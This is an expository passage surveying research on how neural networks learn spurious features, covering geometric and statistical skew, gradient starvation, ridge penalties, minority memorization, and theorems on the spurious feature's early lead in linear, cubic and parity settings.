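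They attribute the drop to geometric skew. The evidence is indirect, because the norm in the theorem has no simple counterpart for the margin of a nonlinear network. As a substitute, they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values before the network fitted its data. This distance grew with the number of images when the learning rate was fixed, but leveled off when the learning rate decayed.

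Statistical skew is easier to isolate because copying an example changes its frequency without changing the geometry. Nagarajan and colleagues took 5,000 images and made ten copies of each, one with each line configuration, which gave 50,000 images with neither skew. They then made a second training set of 455,000 images by adding many duplicates of the images whose line matched their class. Any max-margin classifier would be the same for both sets, but the network trained on the set with duplicates was less robust when the lines changed in strength or no longer matched the class. A similar experiment on handwritten digits gave the same result.

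The network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect the causes are specific to how neural networks learn representations, which a theory of linear classifiers cannot cover.

They also tested what happens when the fifth condition fails. They added a line to one color channel of every image, regardless of class, and made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy dropped by roughly 27% or more. When they erased the photograph from that channel and left only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. The network had been using the photograph in that channel and could not do so without also responding to the line.

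Showing the minority examples more often removes statistical skew completely but leaves geometric skew unchanged, because the set of distinct examples stays the same.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature example, the minority eventually makes the core contribution larger than the spurious one. But when q = 1 there is no minority, so every training example has the margin c + s, and the two contributions grow in a fixed ratio of 1 to B². With B = 2, the core feature supplies a fifth of the margin however long training lasts.

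The core contribution c is also smaller than it would be without the background. With the core feature alone, c satisfies c + e^c = t + 1, so c is about 4.6 at t = 100. With the background, the total margin m satisfies m + e^m = 5t + 1, and c is a fifth of m, or about 1.2 at the same t. The background has already made the loss small, so the core weight receives little gradient.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their analysis, the most frequent features starve less frequent ones of gradient, so the network learns the less frequent ones more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a formal definition and a theorem for the linearized regime. They use "features" to mean the independent directions, found by a singular value decomposition, along which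 the linearized network can change its outputs on the training set, rather than parts of the input such as a bird or a lake. Each feature has a strength, and one feature starves another if increasing the first one's strength lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training.

The theorem covers two features of unequal strength that are weakly coupled, meaning that each example consists mostly of one feature with a little of the other. Training uses the logistic loss with a penalty on the squared weights, so the weights converge to finite values. Under these conditions, the stronger feature starves the weaker one. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to pairs of features in higher dimensions.

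One experiment illustrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units and two classes of points in the plane. At first, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, so a straight line can now separate them. The network then relies almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

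The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the square of the network's outputs instead of its weights. In the linearized theory, this removes the coupling between features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits whose color matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on gray images, which removes the color cue, reached 73.0%.

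This is weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure. A quarter of the labels were random errors, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, and color was the better predictor in training. A classifier that minimized its training error would also have preferred color. Pezeshki and colleagues chose their settings with access to the test data, and they warn that the experiment only tests what the method can do.

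Spectral decoupling did not prevent the network from learning color. On blank images that kept only the misleading color, the networks trained with and without it both scored 9.4%. But the ordinary network was almost certain of its color-based answers, while the one trained with spectral decoupling was unsure enough for a digit's shape to change its prediction.

CelebA is a set of portraits in which hair color correlates with gender. On this dataset, a version of the same penalty with four adjustable settings, two for each class, raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The worst group was blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training set.

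### Squared error and the cost of a weight penalty

The slow decline of the ratio s/c depends on a loss whose gradient fades as margins grow. Squared error behaves differently because it pushes the output toward exactly y and penalizes going beyond it. For the two-feature data with B = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the spurious weight at time t is

w = ½·(e^(−2(1−q)t) − e^(−2qt)).

At q = 0.95, this rises to 0.40 at about t = 1.6, then decays exponentially to below 0.01 by t = 40, so the classifier still learns the spurious feature early but quickly almost stops relying on it.

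*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyzes the solution that such training reaches when inputs have many core and many spurious entries. The label is a linear function of the core entries plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With no penalty on the weights and enough examples for a unique solution, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise, because the least-squares solution equals the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise.

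A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, changes this result. The two-feature data show why. With B = 1, unlimited data and the usual squared error, the spurious weight becomes

w = λ(2q − 1)/[(1 + λ)² − (2q − 1)²].

For q = 0.95 and λ = 0.1, the spurious weight is 0.225 and the core weight is 0.725, compared with 0 and 1 when there is no penalty. Because the features are correlated, the classifier can divide its weight between them. This makes the penalty smaller, since the squared weights add up to about 0.58 instead of 1.

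A moderate penalty λ often improves accuracy on new data that resemble the training set. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and increases with λ. Tuning λ on data like the training set will therefore leave some of this reliance in place.

Nagarajan and colleagues, by contrast, suggest weight decay to remedy statistical skew. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different losses. Under the logistic loss, training without a penalty approaches the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and weight decay speeds this up. Under squared error, training without a penalty soon reaches a solution that ignores the spurious feature, and adding a penalty moves the classifier away from that solution.

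Bombari and Mondelli extend their analysis to random-features models, in which a layer of fixed random units feeds a trained linear output. They prove that such a model is equivalent to linear regression with a penalty whose strength depends on the number of units. So a model's size can affect its reliance on spurious features even when its hidden layer is untrained.

### Memorizing the minority

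A large model can fit minority examples by memorizing details that don't help with new ones, and rely on the spurious feature elsewhere. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using models with far more parameters than they needed to fit the training set. They weighted the examples so that each group counted equally in the loss. Without this weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size.

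For Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random features of each image. For CelebA, they trained networks of different widths.

| Data and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
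| CelebA, networks that fit all the training data | 0% | Over 60% for the widest |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as model size increased. The small models could not memorize, so they could reduce the heavily weighted minority loss only by using the core feature. The large models could reach zero training error with more than one solution.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the choice by how many examples each solution has to memorize. Their simulation had 3,000 training examples with q = 0.9, and each input had 100 noisy core entries and 100 much cleaner spurious ones. The core entries were so noisy that the best classifier using only them would misclassify about 16% of examples, or roughly 480 in the training set. A classifier using only the spurious entries would misclassify the 300 minority examples, so it would have fewer to memorize.

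The simulated results match this account. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models leveled off at around 55%. With q = 0.5, a classifier that used the spurious feature would have to memorize 1,500 examples, and the large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. The large models also did best when the spurious entries contained only noise.

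This count is closely related to geometric skew. In both cases, a solution that uses the spurious feature and treats the minority as exceptions needs smaller weights than one that fits every example from the core feature. The core feature in the simulation is noisy, though, which violates the first condition for an easy task. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the effect doesn't require noise, as long as some examples are harder to fit from the core feature than others.

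If the number of exceptions determines which feature the classifier uses, then removing majority examples should help, even though it discards data. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

Large models can also learn a spurious feature from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random noise, to a few training images of one class and to no other training images. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images out of 50,000 or more were enough to increase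 this count markedly. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

The pattern never appeared with another class, so it had no minority group. In the two-feature example, only examples that contradict the spurious feature push its weight back down. A rare pattern without such counterexamples gets little gradient because few images contain it, but none of that gradient reduces its weight. Weight decay and adding random noise to the inputs both weakened the learned association.

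## How strength and group imbalance give the spurious feature its early lead

On the four points of the two-feature example, a linear classifier learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature when B²(2q − 1) is greater than 1. A network also trains its hidden weights, so its condition could be different. Four analyses published between 2023 and 2026 derive such conditions for data in which each feature is a fixed direction, either added to the input or placed in a patch of it. The two features are equally complex in shape, so any early lead must come from strength, noise or correlation with the label. Below, β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features.

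### Growth in the near-linear first phase

In the data model of Yang and colleagues, each class has its own core vector and each background its own spurious vector, all at right angles to one another. An image of a waterbird on water is the sum of the waterbird vector, the water vector, and Gaussian noise. The network has two fully connected layers, and gradient descent trains both on the squared error. The random starting weights come in pairs that cancel, so every output starts at zero.

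To separate the two features, Yang and colleagues consider the network's output when its input is one feature vector on its own. This output is the feature's contribution. Their first theorem gives the size of each contribution after t steps, up to small errors:

core: K·t·β_c² × (share of examples in the class)

spurious: K·t·β_s² × (share with this background and this label − share with this background and the other label)

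The constant K depends on the learning rate, the input length and the activation function. If the two classes are equally common, the factors in parentheses are ½ and ½(2q − 1), so the spurious feature leads when β_s²(2q − 1) is greater than β_c². This is the condition from the linear example, with B as the ratio of the two strengths.

The formula also covers unequal classes. The Waterbirds dataset has 1,057 waterbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land, 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. Photographs don't fit the data model, but the counts show how large the group imbalance is on each background.

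| Feature | Share that multiplies its squared strength |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,113/4,795 = 0.23 |
| Water | (1,057 − 184)/4,795 = 0.18 |
| Landbird | 3,682/4,795 = 0.77 |
| Land | (3,498 − 56)/4,795 = 0.72 |

For the network to learn the background faster than the bird, water would have to be about 13% stronger than the waterbird, and land about 3% stronger than the landbird. With groups this unequal, the minority examples do little to slow the learning of the background.

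The proof relies on a result by Hu and colleagues (2020) that a wide two-layer network stays close to a linear function of its input early in training. While the outputs are near zero, the error on each example nearly equals its label, so every step adds almost the same vector, the average of label times input, to the weights of the linear function. The core vector always enters this average with the same sign. The spurious vector enters with one sign for majority examples and the opposite sign for minority examples, so the two groups' contributions partly cancel. The noise averages out. Strength appears squared because a longer vector both adds more to the average and produces a larger output when it is present in an input.

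This theorem holds for a number of steps of order √(d^(1−ε)/η), where d is the input length, η is the learning rate and ε is a small positive constant. The assumptions on the data keep both strengths bounded as d grows, and under them both contributions are still close to zero when this period ends. The theorem therefore compares growth rates in a network that has fitted almost nothing.

Even so, within each class, the network's outputs for majority examples already move toward their label faster than its outputs for minority examples. Yang and colleagues prove that the two groups become nearly separable by output alone. For this to happen, the spurious feature only has to contribute enough to the output to stand out from the noise, even if it doesn't lead. Their training method, SPARE, uses this gap to find minority examples without group labels.

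### When the linear fit converges

A second theorem applies later, after of order d·log d/η steps, when the linear approximation has converged to its best fit. Its bound uses the noise-to-signal ratio R, here the standard deviation of the noise along a feature divided by the feature's length (the square root of the ratio of variances given earlier). For majority examples, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output. If R_s is a tenth of R_c, that is at most about 0.14 of an output that should be 1.

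The proof compares the best fit to the majority with a classifier that uses only the spurious feature. That classifier's average output is exactly right on every majority example, and its only error comes from the small noise along the spurious feature. The best fit can't have a larger error than this. Any weight on the core feature adds that feature's larger noise, so the best fit must put little weight on it.

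The argument treats the training set as if it contained only majority examples, then corrects for the minority. The correction is negligible only if the minority's share shrinks toward zero as the data set grows. This assumption makes a large difference. The table gives the best linear fit in the same data model with unlimited data, R_c = 0.3, and R_s = 0.03. The bound is 0.14 in each case.

| Majority share q | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Average minority margin |
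|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

At q = 1, the core feature is almost unused, and its contribution is well below the theorem's bound. At q = 0.99, its contribution is above the bound. At q = 0.95, the core feature contributes more than the spurious one, and the average minority example is on the correct side of the boundary. Waterbirds has q = 0.95, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a network to ignore the bird at this stage, even if the background is ten times cleaner.

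Yang and colleagues also argue, without proving it, that the spurious contribution persists throughout training because it has already made the loss on the majority small. By that stage the network is starting to learn nonlinear functions, which neither theorem covers.

### The objection to linearization

Both theorems describe a network only while it behaves like a linear model, so it is unsurprising that the first reproduces the linear example's condition. Neither theorem shows that hidden neurons turn toward the background, and the results of George and colleagues suggest that the spurious feature's lead could be larger in a network that learns features.

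A more technical gap is that the theorems need the network and the linear function to agree on inputs that never occur in training, namely single feature vectors, such as water with no bird and no noise. Hu and colleagues' result only guarantees that the two agree on average over the training examples. Yang and colleagues assume they also agree on single feature vectors, arguing that the training set represents these features well. They checked this on colored handwritten digits, where a two-layer network and its linear approximation had similar losses on the full images, on color alone and on digits alone. The separation of the groups doesn't depend on this assumption.

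Experiments with larger networks do show an early lead. Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on digits in five classes, with 99.5% of each class in its own color. Until the second epoch, color almost completely determined the output. On Waterbirds, the network's output barely changed when they gave it only the background, but changed a lot when they gave it only the bird.

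They also found a correlation that nobody had built into the data, between insects and green leaves. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on nine broad classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, including insects and frogs. After eight epochs, grouping the insect images by the network's outputs separated those with green leaves from the rest, and the network misclassified many frogs as insects. At the end of ordinary training, maps of the influential pixels still highlighted the leaves. Accuracy was 96.0% on average but 80.8% on the minority of frog images. These results support the claim that networks learn some spurious features early, but they don't show that the near-linear mechanism is the reason, because a network that learned features from the first step could behave the same way.

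### Cubic activation and runaway growth

Deng and colleagues analyze a network that has no near-linear phase of this kind. Each input consists of three patches in random order: the core vector times the label y, the spurious vector times the background a, and Gaussian noise. The network is convolutional, and its neurons are small filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum of each patch separately and cubes it, and the network outputs the sum of all these cubes. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the filters from small random weights.

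Let x be a filter's weight along the spurious direction. The filter's response to the spurious patch is (β_s·a·x)³, which equals a·β_s³·x³ because a is ±1. The gradient of this response with respect to x is proportional to β_s³·x². Majority examples push x up and minority examples push it down. At the start, every example has a gradient factor of ½, so the two groups' net effect is proportional to 2q − 1. The weight along the core direction follows the same rule, except that every example pushes it up. For each weight, one step of gradient descent gives

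new x = x + ηAx²,

where A is proportional to β_s³(2q − 1) for the spurious feature and to β_c³ for the core feature.

When a weight doubles, its growth rate quadruples. For very small steps, a weight that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − A·x₀·t) after time t, which becomes infinite at t = 1/(A·x₀). The weight of a feature with a somewhat larger A therefore starts growing rapidly while the other feature's weight is still close to its starting value.

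Suppose the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, q is 0.95, and both weights start at the same positive value. The ratio of the two rates is 2³ × 0.9, or 7.2.

| Share of the time to spurious takeoff | Spurious weight, as a multiple of its start | Core weight, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.16 |

When the spurious weight takes off, the core weight has grown by only about 16%, so with cubic activation the spurious feature almost completely dominates the output. In a linear model with the same strengths and the same q, the spurious contribution would be 3.6 times the core contribution throughout this early phase, and the core would make up more than a fifth of the output. With cubic activation, the effect is similar even if the rates differ by only 10%. The core weight has then grown elevenfold when the spurious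 weight takes off, but it started so small that it is still tiny.

The starting weights also matter. The update always adds a positive amount, so a negative weight shrinks toward zero and its filter learns nothing useful. In the proof, the filter with the largest positive starting weight along the spurious direction determines when takeoff happens. The network has enough filters that the largest starting weights along the two directions are similar in size, so chance differences between them rarely outweigh a large difference in rates.

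The theorem is asymptotic and covers training up to a time T₀ of order 1/(η·β_s³·σ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ₀ is the typical size of a starting weight. At T₀, at least one filter has a spurious weight of order 1/β_s, while every core weight is still of order σ₀. The proof assumes that β_c³ shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer, while β_s³(2q − 1) stays roughly constant. The separation must be this large because the bounds leave out constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example with the ratio of 7.2, which is only arithmetic on the update rule.

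Deng and colleagues derive two practical tests from the update rule. The network learns the spurious feature first if β_s³(2q − 1) is greater than β_c³, and it learns the core feature first if β_c is greater than β_s. A spurious feature that is only slightly stronger than the core feature can meet neither condition. For example, with q = 0.75 and β_s = 1.2·β_c, β_s³(2q − 1) is only 0.86·β_c³. The paper's bounds overlap in this case, so they don't show which feature the network learns first, but the initial gradients favor the core feature.

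### What happens after the theorem stops

T₀ is roughly when the spurious feature starts to produce sizable margins. From then on, the gradient factors on majority examples shrink and the simple update rule no longer holds, so the spurious weight levels off instead of becoming infinite. The theorem covers training only up to T₀, when the network has barely begun to learn the core feature, so it doesn't rule out the network learning that feature later. The zero worst-group accuracy that Deng and colleagues derive also applies to the network at T₀.

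Their own gradient formula gives reason to expect further learning, because every example pushes the core weight up at every step. We can estimate the delay roughly by ignoring the noise patch. The spurious weight levels off when the pushes from the two groups cancel. By then, the gradient factor averaged over all examples has fallen from 0.5 to 2q(1 − q), which is 0.095 at q = 0.95, so the core weight grows at about a fifth of the rate it otherwise would. In the example with the ratio of 7.2, the core weight starts to grow rapidly after about another 33T₀.

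This delay affects how to interpret the paper's simulation. Deng and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples with β_c = 0.2, β_s = 1 and a majority share of 0.98, and trained 40 filters until convergence. Overall test accuracy was 97.7%, and worst-group accuracy was zero. When they swapped the two strengths and kept the same majority share, the network learned the core feature, as the theory predicts. In the first setting, the ratio of the rates is 120, and the same calculation gives a further wait of about 1,500 times T₀. The loss would hardly change for most of that time, so a run could appear to have converged long before the network could learn the core feature, although the simulation doesn't establish that this happened.

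### When the core feature is imperfect too

In both models so far, the core feature always agrees with the label. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023), it disagrees with the label in a fixed share of examples. The share in which the spurious feature disagrees varies between environments, which are parts of the training data collected under different conditions. Both feature vectors have length 1 and lie in the same patch, and a second patch contains noise. The network is convolutional, with two layers and fixed output weights, and is trained on the logistic loss.

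Their main theorem uses a linear activation, so the network is again a linear function of its input. It covers two training environments in which the spurious feature agrees with the label more often, on average, than the core feature does. The network learns both features, but the spurious weight grows by more than the core weight at every step. The proof tracks a recursive equation for the two weights over the whole run, whereas the theorems above cover only an early phase.

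Chen and colleagues give an example with a core feature that is right 75% of the time and a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. If the environments are the same size, the spurious feature is right 85% of the time overall, so q = 0.85. The first step is proportional to 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7 for the spurious feature and 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 for the core feature, so the spurious weight initially grows 1.4 times as fast as the core weight.

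This lead has a different cause from the others. In Chen and colleagues' model, the two features make independent errors, and the spurious feature is the better predictor until the test data change. The classifier with the lowest loss on the training mixture therefore gives the spurious feature about 1.6 times the weight of the core feature. Gradient descent approaches this classifier, so the lead lasts for the whole of training, whereas it ends in the two-feature example, where the core feature is perfect.

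A classifier with these weights follows the spurious feature whenever the two features disagree, so it would score 10% on test data where the spurious feature is right only 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained networks on the colored digits that Pezeshki and colleagues had used, in which color and shape have about these reliabilities. Ordinary training reached 12% to 17% accuracy on the changed test images.

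The two-feature model fits the reverse case less well. In a second version of the digits, shape was right 90% of the time and color only 75% or 80%. The two-feature model would always follow shape and score 90%, but ordinary training reached only about 73% or 74%. One likely reason is that shape is harder to learn than color, a difference that a model with two directions of equal length can't represent.

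### Objectives designed for changed data

If ordinary training learns some of the core feature, a different training objective might strengthen it. Chen and colleagues study invariant risk minimization, a method meant to find features on which the same output classifier is best in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, adds a loss penalty that is large when rescaling the network's outputs would reduce the loss in some environment.

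They prove three results about how this penalty affects learning.

- A network trained from random weights with a heavy penalty learns almost nothing of either feature, because the penalty is easiest to satisfy with outputs near zero.
- After ordinary training has converged and learned both features, a step of IRMv1 strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one.
- If ordinary training has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the core feature, a step of IRMv1 weakens the core feature further.

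The penalty therefore reweights features that the network already has and rarely adds new ones. If ordinary training stops before the core feature has grown, the spurious feature's early lead can do lasting damage under such a method. All three results apply only to IRMv1, and the second and third also assume a linear activation and describe a single step. The conclusion about other objectives is based on experiments.

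Chen and colleagues held the features fixed and applied seven such objectives. On the first set of colored digits, IRMv1 reached 59.8% with features from ordinary training and 70.6% with features from their own method, FeAT, which repeatedly trains the network on examples it previously got wrong while preserving what it has learned. The reference ceiling was 72.0%. Feature quality also mattered for the other objectives, though less in several cases.

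Results on six realistic data sets, including tissue scans, satellite images and online comments, were less clear. The better features changed IRMv1's scores by −0.1 to 2.3 points, and on four of the six the change was no larger than the spread between runs. The features were not fixed in these tests, so training with each objective could change them more. The experiments support the claim strongly on colored digits but only weakly on the realistic data sets.

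### The 2026 spiked model

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* also uses the linearized regime. Its inputs have separate core and spurious parts and follow a spiked covariance model, a standard description of data that vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. The spurious feature takes the lead when β_s(2q − 1) > β_c.

Under this condition, the theorem guarantees an initial period of training in which majority examples have positive margins and minority examples have negative ones. The proof compares the initial growth rates of the core and spurious parts of the margin. If the spurious part grows faster, it determines the sign of the margin whenever the two parts have opposite signs.

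The result has two limitations. The margins are averages over random starting weights, so a single network could behave differently. The theorem also shows only that the period has some positive length and gives no lower bound on it, so the minority could be misclassified for many epochs or only for a moment.

### Comparing the conditions

In all four analyses, the spurious feature's advantage is scaled down in proportion to 2q − 1. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the core feature is scaled down in the same way because it also has errors. If the core feature is perfect and the two features are equally strong, the spurious feature has no lead under any of the conditions when q is below 1. To gain an early lead, the spurious feature must therefore be correlated with the label and also be either stronger or more reliable than the core feature.

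The conditions raise strength to different powers, partly because the papers compare different quantities. Yang et al. and Deng et al. both define strength as the length of the feature vector, but Yang et al. compare the features' contributions to the output, while Deng et al. compare the weights along the features. With equal weights on both features, the growth rates depend on strength as follows.

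| Activation | Growth of the weight | Growth of the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | β | β² |
| Cubic | β³ | β⁶ |

The square in one paper and the cube in the other therefore describe different quantities. For the cubic network, the cube is still the relevant power for determining which feature takes off first, because the time to takeoff depends on how the weight grows.

The first power in the 2026 condition is harder to interpret because the paper deliberately avoids a strict definition of strength and treats the strengths as unknown non-negative numbers. If strength means the extra variance along a special direction, it has the units of a squared length, and the condition is essentially the one Yang and colleagues found. If it means length, the condition is stricter. The first reading is more natural because the theorem concerns margins, which are contributions to the output.

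The choice of power matters a lot when the groups are nearly balanced but hardly at all when they are very unequal. The table shows how many times stronger the spurious feature must be for each of the three conditions to hold, assuming strength means length in all three.

| Condition for a spurious lead | q = 0.55 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_s(2q − 1) > β_c | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| β_s²(2q − 1) > β_c² | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
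| β_s³(2q − 1) > β_c³ | 2.15 | 1.26 | 1.04 |

At the majority share of Waterbirds, a background 11% stronger than the bird would satisfy every condition. At q = 0.55, a background three times as strong as the bird would lead in the cubic network but not quite in the linear one.

Researchers can't check these thresholds directly on photographs, because a lake or a duck isn't a single direction with a length. Deng and colleagues call Waterbirds consistent with their theory because the background is much easier to learn than the bird, but they don't measure the strength of either. The 2026 paper comes closer by recording a ResNet-50's average outputs for landbirds on land every few epochs, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The outputs for the background settle much faster than those for the bird. This confirms that the background leads in the largest group (73% of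 the training set), but a difference in shape or noise could produce the same curves as a difference in strength.

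## How a simple spurious feature holds back a complex core feature

The conditions in the last section compare features of the same shape. In photographs, the core and spurious features usually differ in kind. For example, a patch of blue is a simpler cue than the outline of a duck. Two papers isolate this difference by giving every input the same size and making the core feature depend on more inputs than the spurious one does. Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate how much a simple feature slows the learning of a complex one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove, for one pair of features, that the network can still ignore the core feature after training for about as long as it would need to learn that feature alone.

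### Two parities of different degree

Each example in Qiu and colleagues' data consists of n inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of c core inputs. The spurious feature is the product of s other inputs, where s is smaller than c, and the remaining inputs are irrelevant. To generate an example, Qiu and colleagues make the two products agree with probability q and disagree otherwise. They then draw the inputs at random from all combinations that fit this choice.

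Knowing only some of the core inputs doesn't help predict the label. With four core inputs, someone who knows three still has only a 50% chance of guessing the label, because the fourth can flip the product. Of all the products of the n inputs, only the full core product and the full spurious product correlate with the label, with correlations of 1 and 2q − 1 respectively. So a network can't improve its predictions by finding the core inputs one at a time. The staircase functions in the same paper do allow such gradual progress.

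Qiu and colleagues note that their data meet the five conditions that Nagarajan and colleagues set for an easy task, so noise in the core feature can't explain any delay in learning it.

### The gap in the first gradients

Ignoring its small bias, a ReLU neuron whose hidden weights are all +1 is active when more than half of the inputs are +1. As with the faint linear cue, the first change in a hidden weight depends on the label times the matching input, averaged over the examples that activate the neuron. For a core input, the label times the input is the product of the other c − 1 core inputs, because the input's square is 1. The change therefore depends on how closely that product correlates with the majority sign of all n inputs.

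The correlation between the majority sign and a product of inputs falls quickly as the product gets longer. With 101 inputs, the majority sign has a correlation of 0.08 with any single input. The size of the correlation is about 0.0008 for a product of three inputs and about 0.000025 for a product of five. A single input can decide a close majority, but a product of several inputs is positive about half the time whichever way the majority goes.

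The same reasoning applies to the spurious inputs, with s − 1 in place of c − 1 and an extra factor of 2q − 1. Irrelevant inputs also receive a small change, so Qiu and colleagues measure how far each kind of input stands out from them. If M(k) is the correlation between the majority sign and a product of k inputs, the gaps are

spurious input: (q − ½) · |M(s − 1) − M(s + 1)|

core input: ½ · |M(c − 1) − M(c + 1)|

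The table gives the ratio of the two gaps for 101 inputs, a spurious product of two inputs and q = 0.9.

| Degree of the core product | Spurious gap divided by core gap |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78 |
| 6 | about 2,500 |
| 8 | about 46,000 |

For large n, M(k) shrinks like n^(−k/2), so the ratio grows like (2q − 1) · n^((c − s)/2), which is exponential in the difference between the degrees. The majority share affects the ratio only through the factor 2q − 1, so a weak correlation is enough to give a much simpler feature the larger first gradient. With 21 inputs, a spurious feature of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, the spurious gap is larger for every q above about 0.52.

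When the starting weights are random, the correlation with the spurious product also pushes on the weight of every input outside that product, in a direction that depends on the neuron's starting weights. For degrees 2 and 6 in the example above, this push is about 26 times as large as a core input's own signal, so in any one neuron the core inputs are barely distinguishable from the irrelevant ones.

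### How much the core gradient shrinks

Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. Its output is then m times the spurious product for some number m, which gives majority examples a margin of m and minority examples a margin of −m. Training increases m until the two groups' pushes on it balance. In terms of the gradient factor g, this happens when

q · g(m) = (1 − q) · g(−m),

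and the solution is m = log(q/(1 − q)). It is 2.2 at q = 0.9 and 4.6 at q = 0.99. In the linear two-feature example, the spurious contribution settled at half this value, because the growing core feature had already improved the minority margins.

At this output, the gradient factor is 1 − q for each majority example and q for each minority example. The majority makes up a share q of the data and the minority a share 1 − q, so each group contributes q(1 − q) to the average and the total is 2q(1 − q). In a network with no spurious feature to learn, the factor would still be ½ for every example. The gradient on the core weights is therefore

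2q(1 − q) / ½ = 4q(1 − q)

times what it would be without the spurious correlation. That is 0.36 at q = 0.9 and about 0.04 at q = 0.99.

Because the two groups now contribute equally, the weighted training set behaves like a balanced one, and the spurious product no longer correlates with the label. The gradient on the core weights has the same direction as in balanced data but is smaller, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate. A spurious feature that has reached its best output therefore delays learning of the core feature but does not lead the network away from it.

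Learning the core feature also takes more data. Half of the core gradient comes from the rare minority examples, so an estimate from a small batch is noisier relative to the gradient's size. By a rough calculation, a batch needs 1/(4q(1 − q)) times as many examples to estimate the core gradient with the same relative precision, or about 25 times as many at q = 0.99.

The slowdown eases once the network starts to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the fraction of the core gradient that remains at any core margin, assuming that the spurious output keeps adjusting to its best value. As the core margin grows, this fraction rises from 4q(1 − q) toward the square root of that value. At q = 0.99, it rises from about 0.04 toward about 0.2.

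### Delay across degrees and majority shares

The factor 4q(1 − q) does not depend on the degree of either feature, but degree affects how long the slowdown lasts. A simpler spurious feature reaches its full output earlier, so it slows the core feature for longer. To roughly estimate the combined effect, we can assume that the network learns the spurious feature all at once, after some fraction of the time the core feature would need alone, and that core learning then continues at 4q(1 − q) times its normal speed. The last three columns give the total time to learn the core feature, as a multiple of the time it needs alone.

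| q | Core gradient multiplied by | Spurious feature learned at 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 23 | 13 | 3.4 |

Two patterns in this table match what Qiu and colleagues measured. They trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on fresh examples and counted the epochs until the sign of the output reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy. They repeated most settings 30 times.

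Learning time changed little with q up to about 0.8, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this threshold: the spurious feature has the larger first gradient only when q is high enough, and a network has more trouble unlearning spurious neurons at high q. The first reason seems too weak for parities of very different degrees, where the spurious feature can have the larger first gradient once q is slightly above 0.5. The factor 4q(1 − q) gives a simpler explanation, since it is still 0.64 at q = 0.8 and falls steeply only near 1.

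Simpler spurious features caused longer delays in the measurements, as they do in the table, but a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one still slowed learning substantially. The table shows a similar effect when q is high. At q = 0.99, a spurious feature that takes 90% as long to learn as the core feature more than triples the total time.

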